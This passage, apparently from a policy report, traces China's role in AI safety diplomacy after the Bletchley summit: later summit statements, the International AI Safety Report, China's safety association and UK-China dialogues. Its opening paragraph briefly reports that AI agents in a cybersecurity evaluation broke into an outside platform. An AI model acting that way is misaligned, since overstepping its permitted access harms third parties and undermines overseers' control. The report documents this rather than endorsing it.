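The Bletchley summit may have helped the first of these talks slightly, since Biden and Xi met just after their governments had agreed on a common description of the danger. It is unlikely to have caused the 2026 talks. Recent incidents better explain the agenda of those talks. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described in August.

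### China at the later summits

China attended all three summits that followed Bletchley. China, Britain and the United States each left at least one statement unsigned.

| Summit | Main statement by governments | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
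| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

#### Seoul

The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes the Chinese government, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Concordia AI and Tencent, all of which had also been at Bletchley Park. Alibaba, which had attended the Bletchley summit, is not on the list.

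China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign its main ministerial text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The UK government lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories. China was the only one of the 20 governments on the list of participants that did not sign, though that list is incomplete, since eight other countries signed without appearing on it.

Beijing has not publicly explained why it did not sign. The signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose "severe risks", but China had already accepted the word "catastrophic" six months earlier, so the description of the danger is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

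At Seoul, the Chinese company Zhipu AI went further than its government by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In these commitments, leading AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks with the risk thresholds at which they would act. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined during the Paris summit.

A Chinese industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology later adapted the commitments that companies had made at the Seoul meeting. Seventeen companies signed the Chinese version, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues see it as evidence that ideas from abroad can spread in China when they suit its interests, though they leave open whether it will bring Chinese practice closer to international standards. Bletchley contributed indirectly, because the governments there had planned the Seoul meeting.

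#### Paris

Fifteen months after Bletchley, China sent a vice premier, its most senior representative at any of the four summits, to Paris. It signed the closing statement with France, India and dozens of other countries. Britain, which had defended its decision to bring China into the common statement at Bletchley, refused to sign, as did the United States. The British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did not cover national security enough.

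The Paris summit is a poor test of China's views on extreme risks, because the French hosts focused more on access to AI, its economic benefits and its environmental harms. Singer and colleagues also noticed a change in the new AI safety institutes. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither country discussed the possibility of humans losing control of advanced systems.

#### New Delhi

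China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which appeared later than expected (Fortune (2026)). Britain was also among the 88 signatories, according to ThePrint. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives the total as 86 countries and two international organisations, and reports that the text contains no concrete commitments.

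Safety had also become a smaller part of the agenda by the AI Impact Summit in 2026. ThePrint lists seven pillars, one of which is "secure and trusted AI", while most of the others concern growth, skills, science and wider access. In the official text, the participants start from the idea that the promise of AI is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Wu Zhaohui had made much the same argument at Bletchley Park.

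China's delegation made little impression at the 2026 summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) quotes one participant who called the Chinese presence "almost nonexistent". The summit coincided with Chinese New Year, which is a simpler explanation than a loss of interest. Vice Minister Chen Jiachang did speak at the plenary and described China's achievements in AI, Tsinghua I-AIIG reported.

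The Bletchley summit made it normal for China to take part in later AI summits. Once Britain had invited China to the first one, any later host would have had to explain leaving it out. France and India might well have invited China anyway, since neither shared all of Washington's concerns about China.

Trager's hope for the summits has come only partly true. They continued to bring Chinese and American officials together, but the statements became broader as more countries signed them, and the two governments took their most specific proposal, the alert system, to bilateral talks. The summits are also a weak test of Liz Truss's prediction that China would not keep to what it signed, because the signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to little more than continued discussion.

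### The International AI Safety Report

On the summit's second day, governments agreed to support a scientific report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the full edition appeared in January 2025.

According to Singer and colleagues, three leading Chinese scientists helped oversee the work. They name two of them: Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who sat on the expert advisory panel, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, who was a senior adviser. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers.

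Governments were to nominate the panel's members, so Zeng's place on it suggests that Beijing kept the promise Rishi Sunak said every country had made. Zhang's and Ng's roles are weaker evidence of the Chinese government's involvement, because the report's organisers could choose advisers and writers for their individual expertise.

The International AI Safety Report has the clearest link to Bletchley of anything that has followed. Chinese scientists might have contributed to it even if their government had not attended the summit, since several already worked with Yoshua Bengio. But the panel would have been much less likely to include a Chinese government nominee.

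The United States originally supported the report but did not back the second edition, which came out shortly before the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Critics of the invitation in 2023 had worried about China's commitment to anything agreed at Bletchley Park, but in this case the United States pulled back.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, at an official side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

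The fullest account of the association is the Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, who supplemented their interviews with a review of hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Little else had been published about the association, so much of what they say about people's motives can't be checked against other sources.

#### How it came about

Singer and colleagues trace the association's international origins to Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. The announcements gave a group of well-connected Chinese experts a model and a reason to want an equivalent. The group included Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

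Progress was slow. The first sign that China might create such a body came in June 2024, when Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. In July, the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to supervise AI safety, but did not make clear which risks they meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a Chinese safety network, five months before the official launch.

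This sequence supports the claim that Bletchley helped, though indirectly. Britain would have announced its institute even if Wu had not attended, and Chinese experts could have read about it at home. But attending exposed China's scientists and officials to the idea in person and showed that Beijing approved of discussing the subject with foreign governments. The 15 months between the summit and the launch also left time for domestic politics to determine whether anything would happen.

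#### What it does

The study's main reservation is that the association represents China abroad more than it examines models at home. The British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, but Singer and colleagues could find no separate budget, staff or research teams at the Chinese association. Its website was only in English and gave a telephone number and address at Tsinghua.

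Some of the association's members test models, though the association does not direct this work. The Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have looked for problems ranging from content that harms China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The quality of the testing is sometimes unclear.

The association's relationship with the government is also uncertain. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry was responsible. The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which reflects two audiences.

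At the launch, the organisers presented a document that goes beyond the Bletchley Declaration in some respects. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also gives AI safety institutes a role alongside the United Nations, where China had preferred to hold such discussions. The proposals come from experts with official connections, so they show what Beijing was willing to let them advocate rather than what it had agreed to do.

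Such views seem to have reached China's leaders. In April 2025, the Politburo held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the people behind the association may have influenced this, but stress that the leadership's main concern was still economic growth.

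### Talks between Britain and China

Britain's talks with China on AI resumed under a Labour government. When David Lammy, then foreign secretary, went to Beijing in October 2024, Singer urged him to raise AI safety, which Singer considered one of the few areas where the two countries could cooperate.

Chinese and British officials held a dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office chaired it, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Four other Chinese government departments took part, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. The British side included the technology department and the Cabinet Office.

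The two sides agreed to stay in contact on global AI governance, help developing countries build their capacity and carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact. The Chinese account does not mention Bletchley, frontier AI or catastrophic risk. China had sent a science minister to Bletchley Park, but an arms control official chaired its side of these talks, which suggests that Beijing had come to see AI partly as a matter of international security.

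It is unclear whether there was a second round of the China-UK AI dialogue. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, describes a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026 with the same two chairs and the same departments as the first. The date is exactly a year after the first meeting, so this could be an old statement with the wrong year. However, MLex says the meeting was on a Wednesday, which is correct for 2026, while the 2025 dialogue took place on a Tuesday, according to Sun Ye's *China, UK hold AI dialogue to boost safe, inclusive development* (2025). MLex could still have worked out the weekday from a mistaken date, and no official account of a 2026 round has surfaced.

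A higher-level and better-documented meeting took place on 2 June 2026, when Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing for a regular strategic dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026) records that she named AI, trade, finance, energy and climate change among the fields for deeper cooperation. Wang is not reported to have mentioned AI.

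Bletchley probably helped these talks a little by giving officials on both sides experience of working together on AI, but better relations helped more. British and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in July 2023. By June 2026, Wang was describing exchanges between the countries as "fully restored" after Prime Minister Keir Starmer's visit in January.

The improvement had limits. In the autumn, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that China was "highly likely" to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on 4 November that such claims would damage Britain's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). Beijing could pressure Britain over its reputation in AI safety partly because Britain had built so much of that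 reputation at Bletchley Park.

Speaking in Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for closer contact with China. She recalled the Bletchley summit and proposed cooperation on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and safety testing, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She still regarded China as a security challenge and announced no agreement.

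Metreweli also asked AI developers, including those in the United States and China, to let independent testers examine their models before release (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). In 2023, the summit's organisers had ruled out discussing national security tests with China. Her speech is the clearest sign that senior British officials now want to go further with China than they did at Bletchley Park, but China has not yet responded.

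### Signs of separate blocs

Governments have also been organising into separate groups. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers two days before the Bletchley summit and returned to the subject in June 2026. China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding signatories. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed its founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of those five countries attended the Bletchley summit.

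Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that rival systems led by the G7 and China could split technical standards and disrupt the international trade that AI companies depend on. They also warn that new international mechanisms may lack substance.

The G7's work on AI and China's support for a new international body both predate the summit, so Bletchley did not cause this division. Being left out of Sunak's talks on the second day may have strengthened Beijing's wish for an organisation of its own, but no Chinese official is known to have made that connection. The summit did not prevent the division either, although some who wanted China to attend had hoped it would.

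The two groups are not closed to each other. China's president called for "extensive international cooperation" at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and a question in UK Parliament (2026) addressed his call the following week. In November, Mao was still asking for new rules on AI and cybersecurity under the United Nations. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes technology splitting into rival blocs while the major powers begin to agree about the most catastrophic dangers.

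Britain will soon have a chance to build on that agreement when it takes over the presidency of the G20, one of the few groups that include both China and the G7 countries. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain should use the presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, and that it will need both the United States and China to take part.
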